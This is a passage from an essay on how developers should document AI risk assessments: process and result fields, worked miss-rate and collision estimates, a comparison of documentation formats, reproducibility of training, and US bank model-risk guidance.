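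Assumptions are the easiest thing to leave out, because people often don't notice making them. Hawkins and colleagues describe an object classifier whose developers assume it will work in good light, because the sensors, earlier uses and training data all suggest it. If somebody later uses it in the dark, the test results no longer apply, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the assumption has no reason to ask about lighting. Developers using the York method must also monitor their key assumptions for as long as the system operates. This is sensible, because the pneumonia researchers recorded their assumption and later readers still overlooked it.

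The record needs a source for each parameter. The hospital's event chain uses two measured miss rates, but its 0.3, the chance that a delay is fatal, might come from a study of thousands of patients or from a guess in a meeting. The result is 3 deaths a year either way, so a reviewer needs the sources to know which number to challenge. Noting how well each source fits the scenario also helps. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) that gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. Assessors should compare the test conditions with the scenario and record the result as partial evidence, rather than copy the 30% into the risk model.

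Developers should also record the alternatives they tried and dropped. In one of the York examples, five candidate models all reach the minimum accuracy for each of ten types of object, but each model does best on a different type. Picking one is a trade-off, and the right choice may differ between country roads and cities. A reviewer who sees only the chosen model won't know there was a trade-off. The same applies to protective measures. If the hospital decided against replacing its old scanner because of the cost, a reviewer investigating a death will want to know.

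The last process field records who did the work and when. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails*, a development log should show who changed what, when and why. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the assessors' names, roles and organisation. A reviewer needs the names to check whether the person who estimated the risk also stood to gain from the launch, and the dates to check that the estimate came before the decision. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the developers must not see the data for the final verification tests, and the verification log has to document how the team kept the data from them. Developers who had seen the data could fix the particular failures in it without fixing the general problem.

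### The results

Every estimate needs a stated period and a range showing how far the true value might be from the estimate. A 2% chance of a serious failure each year is nearly a 10% chance over five years, so a reviewer who doesn't know which period a figure covers cannot compare it with a limit. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors set one time frame for the whole assessment and document any departure from it.

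The record should give results by condition and subgroup, because an average can hide differences between them, as the hospital's 8% hides the 24%. It should also show where there are no results. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. If the record omits the gaps, a reviewer can't tell which conditions the system handled well and which nobody tested.

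The record has to include failed and unfavourable analyses so that a reviewer can judge how much of the best result is due to luck. Suppose the supplier trains twenty versions of the software, each of which truly misses 8% of tumours, and tests each on a fresh set of 500 X-rays with tumours. The best of the twenty will probably miss slightly under 6%, purely by luck. If the supplier records only that version, the reviewer can't correct for this. Unfavourable results also show where to investigate next. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts a car's stopping distance and passes its tests everywhere except at three points, and they recommend gathering more data around those points. If a developer dismissed the three points as flukes and left them out, the report would show no failures, even though the network is sometimes unsafe.

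A sensitivity analysis shows how much the risk estimate depends on each assumption. The hospital's estimate of 3 deaths a year rises to 4 if the chance that a delay is fatal is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and to 6 if radiologists over-rely on the software. A reviewer with one afternoon should therefore spend it observing how radiologists use the software. Without the analysis, the reviewer would have to rebuild the risk model to find out which assumption matters most.

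The record should give the risk both before and after protective measures. Suppose the hospital replaces the old scanner, so that all its images are sharp. On the earlier figures, expected deaths fall from 3 a year to 0.15. A reviewer who sees only the 0.15 can't tell that nearly all the improvement depends on one machine. If the new scanner breaks down and staff go back to the old one for a month, most of the risk returns during that time.

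The record must also contain the acceptance limit, the decision and the name of whoever made it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several sources for a limit, such as the performance of an existing system, safety standards and the views of experts and users. Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately set no universal thresholds in their catalogue, because a threshold that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another. Developers instead choose and justify their own target ranges. That seems right, but they could then choose the target after seeing the result, and a reviewer can rule this out only if the record contains a dated limit. The name of the person who made the decision lets the reviewer ask whether they had the authority to accept the risk and had seen the unfavourable analyses.

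An acceptance should also come with conditions under which it lapses. For the hospital, these might be a new version of the software or a rise in blurred images to a quarter of the total. Wisakanto and colleagues mention major updates, newly discovered ways to exploit a system and scheduled reviews as triggers for a fresh assessment, and they want an owner to be responsible for starting it. If a patient dies in the fourth year and nobody set any conditions, the reviewer can't establish whether the hospital was still entitled to rely on a decision made in the first year.

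Finally, the record needs links to the underlying files, such as the test images, the code and the minutes of the meeting where someone accepted the risk. Without them, a reviewer cannot check any of the figures. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the logs and datasets of a large project can run to terabytes, so a readable record has to link to most of this material rather than include it. Poretschkin and colleagues give every step of their assessment a code to make it easier to reference. For example, FN-R-CD-CR-01 is the first criterion for controlling changes in a system's fairness over time.

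### Why a reviewer needs both halves

Suppose the hospital's file contains a good test protocol, with 500 X-rays, separate counts for blurred and sharp images, and a limit of 10% on missed tumours. It also contains a signed statement that staff followed the protocol, but no results. An auditor can confirm that the hospital followed its own procedure, but would reach the same conclusion if the software had missed 60% of the tumours and the hospital had bought it anyway. English courts can concentrate on procedure because they have the official's decision and can check whether it has any connection to what the procedure found.

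Recording the results without the process is just as inadequate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues of a model that examines images of the retina. Three specialists decided the correct answers, first by majority vote and later by adjudication, in which they resolved their disagreements case by case. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated answers, so an error rate of 10% under majority vote would be 7% under adjudication. A reviewer who doesn't know where the correct answers came from cannot tell whether an error rate is good, or whether a rival product with a rate of 8% is better or worse.

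### How existing formats compare

The best-known formats for these records predate most of the guidance on AI risk. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner et al., 2023) summarises several of them. A datasheet (Gebru et al., 2018) describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. A model card (Mitchell et al., 2019) has nine sections, including intended use, metrics, training data, and caveats and recommendations.

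*Operationalizing Risk Management for Machine Learning* (Ahmed, Colclough and First, 2019), written by staff at the analytics company QuantumBlack, proposes a risk worksheet. The paper divides model building into more than 125 tasks and links them to a library of known risks. A project team uses the worksheet to plan its responses to these risks and record what it did.

The table compares these formats with the York method, the Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, the workbook in which Wisakanto and colleagues implement their framework, and the two traditional safety engineering documents. The entries show what each format calls for, though a developer can add more.

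| Format | System and data | Scenario | Method, assumptions, sources | Dropped or failed work | Size of the risk | Results by condition | Acceptance and lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Data only | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Model card | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2019 risk worksheet | No | One sentence | No | Dismissed risks | No | No | Actions only |
| York method (AMLAS) | Yes | From elsewhere | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
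| Fraunhofer catalogue | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Mainly severity | Partly | Partly |
| Workbook of Wisakanto and colleagues | Mostly system | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in bands | No | No |
| Hazard log | Partly | Yes | No | No | As a rating | No | Yes |
| Safety case | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Datasheets and model cards describe a dataset or model, but a risk record has to describe a judgement about it. A model card for the hospital's software could report the 24% miss rate on blurred images and a warning about old scanners. It would have no place for the radiologists' 25%, the 3 deaths or the person who judged them acceptable. Brajovic and colleagues propose two more cards, one for the use case and one for the system's operation, which would add some of the missing context. But they leave out how a company governs itself, and accepting a risk is largely a governance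 decision.

The 2019 worksheet has one feature that the others would do well to copy. *Building Fair and Transparent Machine Learning via Operationalized Risk Management* (Ahmed, Colclough and First, 2019) proposes that teams document, for each risk in the library, whether they found it relevant. A reviewer can then distinguish a risk that the team considered and dismissed from one it never thought of. It is also sensible that teams fill in the worksheet before the model is finished, because practitioners told Ahmed and colleagues that filling in checklists afterwards was arduous, and by then it can be too late to redo the work. However, the worksheet doesn't record the size of each risk or who accepted the risk that remained. It also depends on the library, which Ahmed and colleagues concede will never be exhaustive.

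*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) has a similar arrangement, in which auditors go through the steps of a system's lifecycle and document the risks of each component. This makes the work manageable, but some risks don't belong to any one component. The hospital's worst cases arise because the software and the radiologists struggle with the same images, and separate files on the two could both look fine.

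The York method is the most thorough on how people build and test a model. It involves 34 lettered documents, from A to HH, including an erroneous behaviour log in which developers predict what the model will get wrong so that the rest of the system can be designed to handle those errors. But it covers only the machine learning component. The safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk come from a separate analysis of the whole system, and the York argument includes an explicit assumption that this analysis is correct. If the hospital had set its limit on missed tumours at 40%, a developer could follow every step and produce a faultless case for software that misses far too many. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody should use the guidance in isolation.

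In the Fraunhofer catalogue, assessors first rate how much damage a system could do in each of six areas, such as fairness and data protection. They can skip any area they rate low, but reliability can never be rated low. The catalogue's reason is that a system whose reliability didn't matter could be replaced by one that generates random outputs. Skipping areas saves a lot of work, but a mistaken low rating removes a whole area from the file, so the reasons for each low rating are among the first things a reviewer should read. The procedure rates risks by potential damage and threats and has no fixed place for a probability. Brajovic and colleagues call it the most comprehensive guideline they know of, but also find it cumbersome, because a developer who wants to check all the measures that concern data has to consult all six areas.

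The workbook comes closest to the full list of process fields. For each scenario, assessors record the steps, the assumptions and their justification, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how sensitive the result is. A dated final log preserves all of this, but it holds only completed scenarios, so one that assessors abandoned halfway may go unrecorded. The workbook has no set place for results by subgroup, and the acceptance limit and decision lie outside it. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the tool in 2025, it was still an early version in initial user testing.

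A hazard log usually names whoever closed each entry but seldom gives the reasoning behind the rating. A safety case gives the reasoning, but it is biased because its writers set out to show that the system is safe. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that these writers may define a conveniently narrow setting that excludes awkward risks. A safety case also has no obvious place for unfavourable analyses. A developer who combined the York logs with the workbook would cover most of the seventeen fields, but would still have to add a page for the dismissed risks and another for the decision.

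### When the fields are hard to fill in

The hospital bought its software, and the supplier won't disclose the training data, the rejected versions or the test images, so the hospital can't fill in several fields. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that this can significantly limit the quality of an assessment, and they have assessors record their level of access, for example whether they could examine the model's internals or only send it inputs. The hospital should also record what it asked for, when, and what the supplier replied. A reviewer who reads "Supplier refused, 3 May" can tell that the supplier withheld the information and that the hospital went ahead knowing this, which a blank field would not show.

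The hospital can also fill some of the gaps itself. If it tests the software on its own X-rays, it learns the miss rate it needs, the one for its own mix of patients and scanners. The supplier may have trained the software on some of the same images, but X-rays taken after the release of that version can't have been in its training data. A test won't show how many versions the supplier discarded, or when it will change the software without telling anyone. To guard against unannounced changes, the hospital can demand notice of updates in its contract and make its acceptance of the software lapse with any update. If the supplier refuses that too, the hospital has no sound basis for saying how long its risk estimate will hold.

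When a number comes from expert judgement, the record needs each expert's estimate and the rule for combining them. Suppose five cancer specialists estimate the chance that a delay is fatal as 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.7. Their average is 0.3, the hospital's figure, but it would also be 0.3 if all five had agreed on that number. If the hospital followed Wisakanto and colleagues in using the highest reasonable estimate, and the fifth specialist's reasons held up in discussion, expected deaths would be 7 a year instead of 3, so a reviewer would want to read those reasons more than anything else in the file.

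Nobody can rerun a judgement like a test, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates may not be perfectly reproducible. The nearest substitute is to ask different experts the same question, so the record must contain the exact wording of the question and all the evidence the original experts had. Wisakanto and colleagues also stress the independence of assessors' incentives, which suggests recording any ties to the developer. Experts may speak less freely if their names will appear beside their numbers. The hospital could label them A to E in the main record and keep the key separately, although this would make it harder for a reader to find out which of them works for the supplier.

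Some findings are too dangerous to circulate. Suppose testers discover a prompt that gets a language model to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A record detailed enough for an auditor to repeat the test would let any other reader obtain the same instructions. The Alan Turing Institute recommends access controls and redaction for sensitive material in development logs, though it has trade secrets in mind. The developer could split the record into a general part, with the type of harm, the number of attempts, the success rate, the measures taken and the decision, and a restricted annex with the prompt and the model's answers. The York rule about verification data is a modest precedent, since it also keeps information from people who could misuse it and documents how this is done.

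If the developer decides which findings go into the restricted annex, it may classify embarrassing ones as dangerous. The general part should therefore name the person who restricted the annex and give the reason, and at least one independent reviewer should be able to read both parts and confirm that they match. Sometimes even the scenario is dangerous to disclose, because the idea is the main thing an attacker lacks. Most of the record then has to go into the annex, where ordinary reviewers can't check it, and there seems to be no way to avoid this.

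The hospital's record can mostly leave out personal data, since it needs only counts of missed tumours and can link to X-rays that stay in the hospital's archive. The exception is a row for a small subgroup, such as children with a rare tumour at one hospital, which may describe only two patients, whom their neighbours could identify. Merging that row with another protects the patients but hides the result for the group about which least is known. The best compromise is probably to merge the rows in the main table and keep a fuller table in a restricted annex.

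The hospital may eventually also have to delete the images, under rules that differ by country and sector. If it keeps only the software's answers and the correct answers, a reviewer can still recalculate the 8% but can no longer check whether the answers recorded as correct were right. Removing names doesn't guarantee lasting anonymity. Poretschkin and colleagues note the risk that new background information will later allow someone to link anonymous data to a person. Anonymity is therefore an assumption that somebody should review from time to time.

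Deleting sensitive details can also make a system harder to check. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a DeepMind model that was reported to detect acute kidney failure with impressive accuracy. A later analysis showed that 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Nobody could have done that analysis if the developers had removed each patient's sex to protect privacy. The model might still have picked up the difference between the sexes, because other variables often reveal a removed attribute, as Ahmed and colleagues note.

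## How precise the record has to be, with a worked example

A developer can fill in every field of a risk record and still leave it useless, for example by writing only "tested at night". Financial auditors set the level of detail in their own working papers by what a particular reader would need. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit files (ISA 230), requires auditors to write enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand what they did and when, what they found, and what they concluded about significant matters, including the main judgements behind those conclusions.

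An experienced auditor here is someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant rules, the client's business and the accounting issues in its industry. The writer doesn't have to explain basic terms such as "invoice", but can't rely on knowledge that only the team had. Spoken explanations may clarify the file but cannot replace it. The van company would fail on this point alone, because its two engineers remember different speed and sunset rules.

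The standard also covers how to identify the items auditors tested. If they checked a sample of shipping reports, they might record which log the reports came from, the number of the first report and the interval, such as every 125th report after number 12345. Another auditor can then pull exactly the same reports. For a machine learning test, the equivalent is a list of the test files or the rule that selected them.

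A risk record should be precise enough that a competent stranger could repeat the estimate. This is a slightly harder test than whether the stranger could understand the estimate, because people can understand a calculation without being able to repeat it. A competent stranger is someone who has done risk analysis before, knows how developers test machine learning systems, and knows the setting, such as driving at night, but has never spoken to the team. American bank supervisors apply a similar test to the documentation of models.

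If the record includes the right counts, an outsider can repeat most risk estimates with a pocket calculator, without running the machine learning model. But getting the same answer shows only that the arithmetic is right, so the outsider should also be able to replace an input they doubt and see how the result changes.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company tests a delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector on 10,000 video clips, each with one pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The company filmed 9,400 of the clips by day and 600 at night on unlit roads. The detector misses three pedestrians by day and three at night.

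The vehicle drives 100,000 km a year. A night encounter is a pedestrian in its path on an unlit road, and the vehicle has 0.002 of these per kilometre, or 200 a year. When the detector misses someone, a backup sensor can still stop the vehicle, but the company assumes this sensor fails in 10% of those cases. The company will accept at most 0.2 night collisions a year, or one every five years.

The night miss rate is 3 out of 600, or 0.5%, so the expected number of collisions is half the limit:

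200 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.1 a year

But with only three misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.10% to 1.45%. At the upper end, the vehicle would have 0.29 collisions a year, which is over the limit.

Whether the vehicle passes therefore depends on which figure the company compares with its limit. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can use the upper confidence bound to be cautious, or the lower bound to avoid regulatory requirements. Here the lower bound would give about 0.02 collisions a year. The company should decide and record which figure counts before it runs the test. It could also film more clips. If the miss rate stayed at 0.5%, about 1,600 night clips would bring the upper bound just below 1%, the rate at which expected collisions reach the limit.

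Pooling all the clips would make the estimate too low, because 94% of them show daylight and the collisions in question happen in the dark. Six misses in 10,000 clips is 0.06%, which gives 0.012 collisions a year, or one in about 80 years. That is less than an eighth of the proper estimate. The company could lower the pooled figure further by filming more easy daytime clips, without changing the vehicle.

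The backup sensor matters even more. Hawkins and colleagues let developers set weaker requirements for a machine learning component when another part of the system provides redundancy, which is reasonable if that part is independent. If darkness affects the backup too, it might fail in half of the misses instead of a tenth, and expected collisions would rise to 0.5 a year. The estimate reaches the limit when the backup fails in 20% of misses, so the launch decision depends on whether the backup's untested failure rate is above or below 20%.

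| Night miss rate | Backup fails in | Expected collisions a year | Compared with the limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (day and night pooled) | 10% of misses | 0.012 | Far below |
| 0.5% | 10% of misses | 0.1 | Below |
| 1.45% (upper end of interval) | 10% of misses | 0.29 | Above |
| 0.5% | 50% of misses | 0.5 | Above |
| 1.45% (upper end of interval) | 50% of misses | 1.45 | Far above |

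### A vague record and a precise one

The company could record all this as follows:

> Night performance tested, risk acceptable.

It could also write this:

> Detector 4.2 was tested on 3–6 March on clips that each show one pedestrian in the vehicle's path. A miss means the detector did not detect the pedestrian in time to stop from 40 km/h. It had 3 misses in 9,400 daytime clips and 3 in 600 night clips, which came from 40 drives on unlit roads. The night miss rate is therefore 0.5% (95% interval 0.10% to 1.45%). Night encounters come to 200 a year (100,000 km a year × 0.002 per km, counted on our routes in June). We assume the backup sensor fails in 10% of misses, based on the supplier's daytime tests, but nobody has tested it in the dark. Expected night collisions are 200 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.1 a year, or 0.29 at the upper end of the interval. The limit, set on 12 January, is 0.2 a year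 and applies to the central estimate. Ines Duarte, head of operations, accepted the risk on 10 March. Her acceptance lapses with any new detector version or route. The clips, labels, outputs and script are in archive N-17.

| Problem | Can a reviewer find it from the vague record? | Can a reviewer find it from the precise record? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling day and night clips would hide the night risk | No | Yes, from the separate counts |
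| The risk may exceed the limit | No | Yes, 0.29 is above 0.2 |
| The backup may fail more often in the dark | No | Yes, as a doubt, because the source is a daytime test |
| June has short nights, so 200 encounters may be too few | No | Yes, from the month of the count |
| Clips from one drive resemble each other, so the interval may be too narrow | No | Yes, as a doubt, from the 40 drives |
| Someone labelled clips wrongly | No | Only by opening the archive |
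| Nobody considered people lying in the road | No | Only if the reviewer thinks of it |

The vague record may be true, since someone did test the vehicle at night and Duarte did find the risk acceptable. But the record would read the same if the company had used the pooled rate, or if the detector had missed 60 people instead of three.

Even the precise record counts collisions without estimating how badly they would hurt anyone. A competent stranger would quickly notice this gap, because the record gives a speed but no injuries.

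Developers often leave out the interval. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave a single figure with no measure of how much it might vary.

### A published safety case

A real pedestrian detector has a public record that outsiders can check. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues followed the York method and kept the conditions as easy as possible, with clear daylight, a rural road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

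The developers published the code, the trained model, 185 GB of labelled images and the scripts that generated them. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, also gives the commands for reproducing the results. Engineers who had no part in developing the model ran the final test on 208,884 images that the developers had never used.

Recording the counts lets readers check the results. SMIRK has a filter that rejects objects unlike those in the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone. Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed 165 pedestrians, and the detector with the filter missed 2,927. One of the paper's tables gives 2,972 instead, but subtracting the 84,085 detected pedestrians from the total of 87,012 shows that 2,927 is correct. The paper also reports a miss rate of 3.2%, which comes from dividing by all the images, including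 those without a pedestrian. Dividing by only the images with a pedestrian gives 3.4%. Both rates are well under the limit of 7%, so the errors don't change whether SMIRK passes, but nobody could have found them if the record had contained only the word "passed".

As in the invented example, the pooled miss rate hides a group of pedestrians that the system misses more often. With the filter on, SMIRK missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians (22%) who were entering or leaving the picture. Borg and colleagues report this result and say it was expected, since partly hidden people are known to be hard to detect.

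They single out children as the most troublesome group. The counts by group point to another problem:

| Group in the final test | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Male pedestrians | 54 | 2,600 |
| Female pedestrians | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. But 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the filter added were images of men. The only man in the final test images is a construction worker, while the training images show a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes. The most likely explanation is that the filter rejected images of the worker because his outfit was too different from the clothes in the training images. Anyone considering such a system for use near roadworks would need to know this, and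 can learn it only because the paper gives counts for each group with and without the filter.

SMIRK's record of testing is far more detailed than the delivery company's, but it lacks the last step, a risk estimate. It gives no encounter rate, no intervals for the miss rates and no expected number of collisions, so a stranger can re-perform only the test results. It describes severity only in words, "very high" for a missed pedestrian and "high" for braking without cause.

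This makes the filter hard to judge. Within 80 metres, it cut the detector's false positives from 330 to 23 but added 2,762 misses. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking. That might justify the extra misses, but nobody can check without knowing how often cars meet pedestrians and how often they meet things that look like pedestrians.

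The limits have a weak basis. The minimum accuracy of 93% comes from an example that Hawkins and colleagues included in the York guidance only for clarification. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and system tests, but they don't derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. In 25 simulated encounters, the car began to brake every time but still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost its full 16 metres per second. Both of those runs met the test criterion, which was that the car should start braking.

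The team also removed from the record most of the information on which partner had contributed what, because companies in the project were worried about liability. Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work. IAASA's standard requires auditors to record who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Companies will presumably worry more about liability for a vehicle on a public road than they did for a simulator.

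### False precision

A record can describe a rough estimate precisely. "Between 10% and 50%, guessed by two engineers, no night tests" is a good entry for the backup sensor. If the same engineers wrote only "11.3%", the entry would look more scientific but be less informative, because it would omit the range, the source of the estimate and the lack of night tests.

Calculators make this worse. If the company had counted 0.00213 encounters per kilometre and the supplier had reported a miss rate of 9.7%, the result would be 0.1033 collisions a year. The last three digits are meaningless, because the uncertainty in the miss rate alone could make the true figure a fifth or three times as large. The company should report 0.1 and keep the unrounded inputs, so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer.

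An interval can create false precision too, if readers take it to cover everything that might be wrong. The range from 0.10% to 1.45% allows for chance in which 600 clips the company filmed, but not for the possibility that the clips show actors in bright jackets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches to assessing AI risk mostly lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that tests often don't carry over well to real use. It adds that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until measurement improves, a developer with a narrow interval from a doubtful test still needs a large margin.

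Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is harder to record than sampling error, and according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* there is no standard for reporting it. Giving a range, with reasons for it, is probably best. For the backup sensor, a range of 10% to 50% gives 0.1 to 0.5 collisions a year. The limit falls inside that range, so the company can't honestly use a guess to decide whether the limit is met.

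The range also shows what to test next. The company needs to know how often the backup fails when the detector has already missed someone, and its night test produced only three such cases. Even if the backup had worked in all three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. If the company staged 15 more such cases in the dark and the backup worked every time, the upper bound would fall to about 20%, the point at which the estimate meets the limit. These tests would take perhaps a few nights, but nobody would have a reason to run them if the record gave only "10%" without a range.

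### Training that nobody can repeat exactly

A reviewer who retrains the detector with the company's data and code will probably get a slightly different detector. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the program goes through the images. Developers can make these choices repeatable by setting a seed, the number from which the computer generates its random numbers. But *Reproducibility* (2026), from the documentation of the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds don't guarantee identical results across versions of the library or types of computer.

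One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the chips used for training split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The small differences that result can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a study by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in a model's starting values led to a vastly different final model.

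Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much the seed matters by running 186 experiments on image classification and forecasting, each 100 times with different seeds. The results often had long tails, with occasional runs much worse than the rest, and for image classifiers a good average did not go with a small spread. They also cite a study by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software alone shifted overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Nobody has shown that accuracy on night-time pedestrians varies in the same way as accuracy on a class. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust an overall score after retraining, so the delivery company is right to let its acceptance lapse with every new version.

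The Software Engineering Institute in the United States has argued that irreproducibility largely disappears if developers control the random seeds and turn off parallel processing, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Chen and colleagues reproduced seven models exactly, one of them commercial, partly by recording the random choices and replaying them. So exact repetition is often possible on the same equipment, though it is somewhat slower. For large language models, a second training run is usually too expensive anyway.

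A risk record seldom needs training to be exactly repeatable. The estimate of 0.1 collisions applies to one particular detector, so the company should keep that detector and its output for every clip. A reviewer can then recount the three misses in 600 without training anything. The outputs are worth saving along with the detector because rounding can also change a finished model's output from one run to the next.

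Retraining checks a different claim, that the company's method reliably produces detectors this good. For that purpose, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly defines reproducibility as having a traceable experiment, measured variance, and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed. Suppose the company trains ten detectors and records that their night miss rates run from 0.3% to 1.2%. A reviewer who retrains and gets 0.8% has confirmed the finding, although no two of the eleven detectors are identical. A result of 4% would need investigating.

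### Records too long to read

SMIRK's safety case involves 34 documents for one pedestrian on an empty road in perfect weather, and Borg and colleagues conclude that even such a restricted setting produces a large safety case. A safety case for a city at night would involve far more. Beyond some length, the record stops being useful to its intended outside reader, who may have only a week to read it.

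IAASA's standard doesn't require auditors to document every matter they considered or every judgement they made. They can leave out duplicates, superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. Developers should be careful about adopting this exemption, because a team under pressure could easily persuade itself that a bad test run was preliminary. The standard partly guards against this by requiring auditors to document how they dealt with any information they found that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter.

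For large audits, the standard suggests a summary of the significant matters with references to the supporting papers. The delivery company's precise record could serve as that summary, with archive N-17 as the supporting papers. To decide what belongs in the summary, the company can ask whether a different value would change the decision or the reader's trust in it. The backup's 10% belongs there because 20% would bring the vehicle to its limit. The daytime count belongs there too. It doesn't affect the night estimate, but without it a reader couldn't rule out that somebody had pooled the day and night clips. The camera's serial number can stay in the archive.

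Items that required more judgement should be recorded in more detail, which is also the auditors' rule for significant matters. The multiplication needs one line, while the backup assumption needs a paragraph on why the company trusted a daytime test. Without deliberate effort, a file tends to contain more detail on the items that required less judgement, because test software prints pages of results automatically, while somebody has to write down the reasons for the 10%.

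## What the rules in different sectors require

Developers can choose whether to follow the York method or the Fraunhofer catalogue. Banks, medical device makers, car manufacturers and AI companies must also meet record-keeping requirements set by laws and supervisors. These rules differ in what a company must record about the process and the results, how long it must keep the record, and who may see it.

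### Banks in the United States

The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2011 as letter SR 11-7, called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model" could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. Like the financial auditors' rule, this requires only that an outsider can understand the work, not that they can repeat it.

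The letter came with longer guidance, which the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits, also adopted. Supervisors expected documented evidence for every modelling choice, including the theory, key assumptions, data and calculations. Managers who selected a model were to write down the information behind their choice. If a bank could not validate a model before using it, for example because it had too little data, it was to document this and tell the model's users and senior management. The bank's inventory of models was to include the names of the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. It was also to state how long the bank expected each model to remain valid, which datasheets and model cards have no field for.

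Banks were to document their validation work, including comparisons of a model's forecasts with what later happened. They were also to track overrides, cases where staff ignored or changed a model's output, since frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with the model. A bank that called an estimate conservative was expected to define and measure that conservatism, because picking an extreme value from a distribution does not protect the bank if the distribution is wrong. The delivery company's upper figure of 0.29 collisions a year has this problem because it still relies on the untested backup sensor.

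The guidance set no retention period for documentation, and the public had no access to it. The FDIC text lists developers, users, control and compliance staff, and supervisors as those who benefit from good documentation.

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced all this with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Its section headed "Documentation" is two sentences long. The first is that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management", and the second gives examples, such as keeping operations going and tracking recommendations. The guidance no longer includes the test about unfamiliar parties. Its passage on validation still mentions documenting some of how a model was built, including key modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data selection. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance,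 but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

The new guidance also covers fewer banks and fewer models. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old guidance was aimed at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the new one is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion. A "model" must now be complex, which excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. In 2011 the supervisors had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. The delivery company's estimate is a single multiplication, so a bank that estimated a risk this way would probably no longer have a model to document.

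Generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, are also out of scope. The stated reason is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning models, such as a bank's neural network for credit scoring, remain in scope.

There are decent arguments for the change. The supervisors cite fifteen years of experience and feedback from the industry, and they point out that what suits one bank may not suit another. Orrick reports a more specific complaint that banks, especially small community banks, were being held to the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency, which supervises national banks, had already needed to clarify in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate every model each year. A small bank with three simple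 models gains little from a file designed for a large bank. Leaving out generative AI also makes some sense, because both the old and the new guidance define a model by its quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that drafts letters makes no forecasts that a bank could compare with later events.

The best argument against the change is in the 2011 guidance, which warned that people who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it and told banks to provide incentives. That is presumably still true of developers, and the threat of criticism from a supervisor was one of the stronger incentives.

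Novelty is also a poor reason to exempt a system from documentation, though it does justify not prescribing a particular test, which may soon be out of date. The less experience anyone has with a system, the more a later reviewer depends on knowing what its developers assumed and what they could not check. For new models, the old guidance had banks record what they had been unable to validate, and a bank could do the same for a chatbot.

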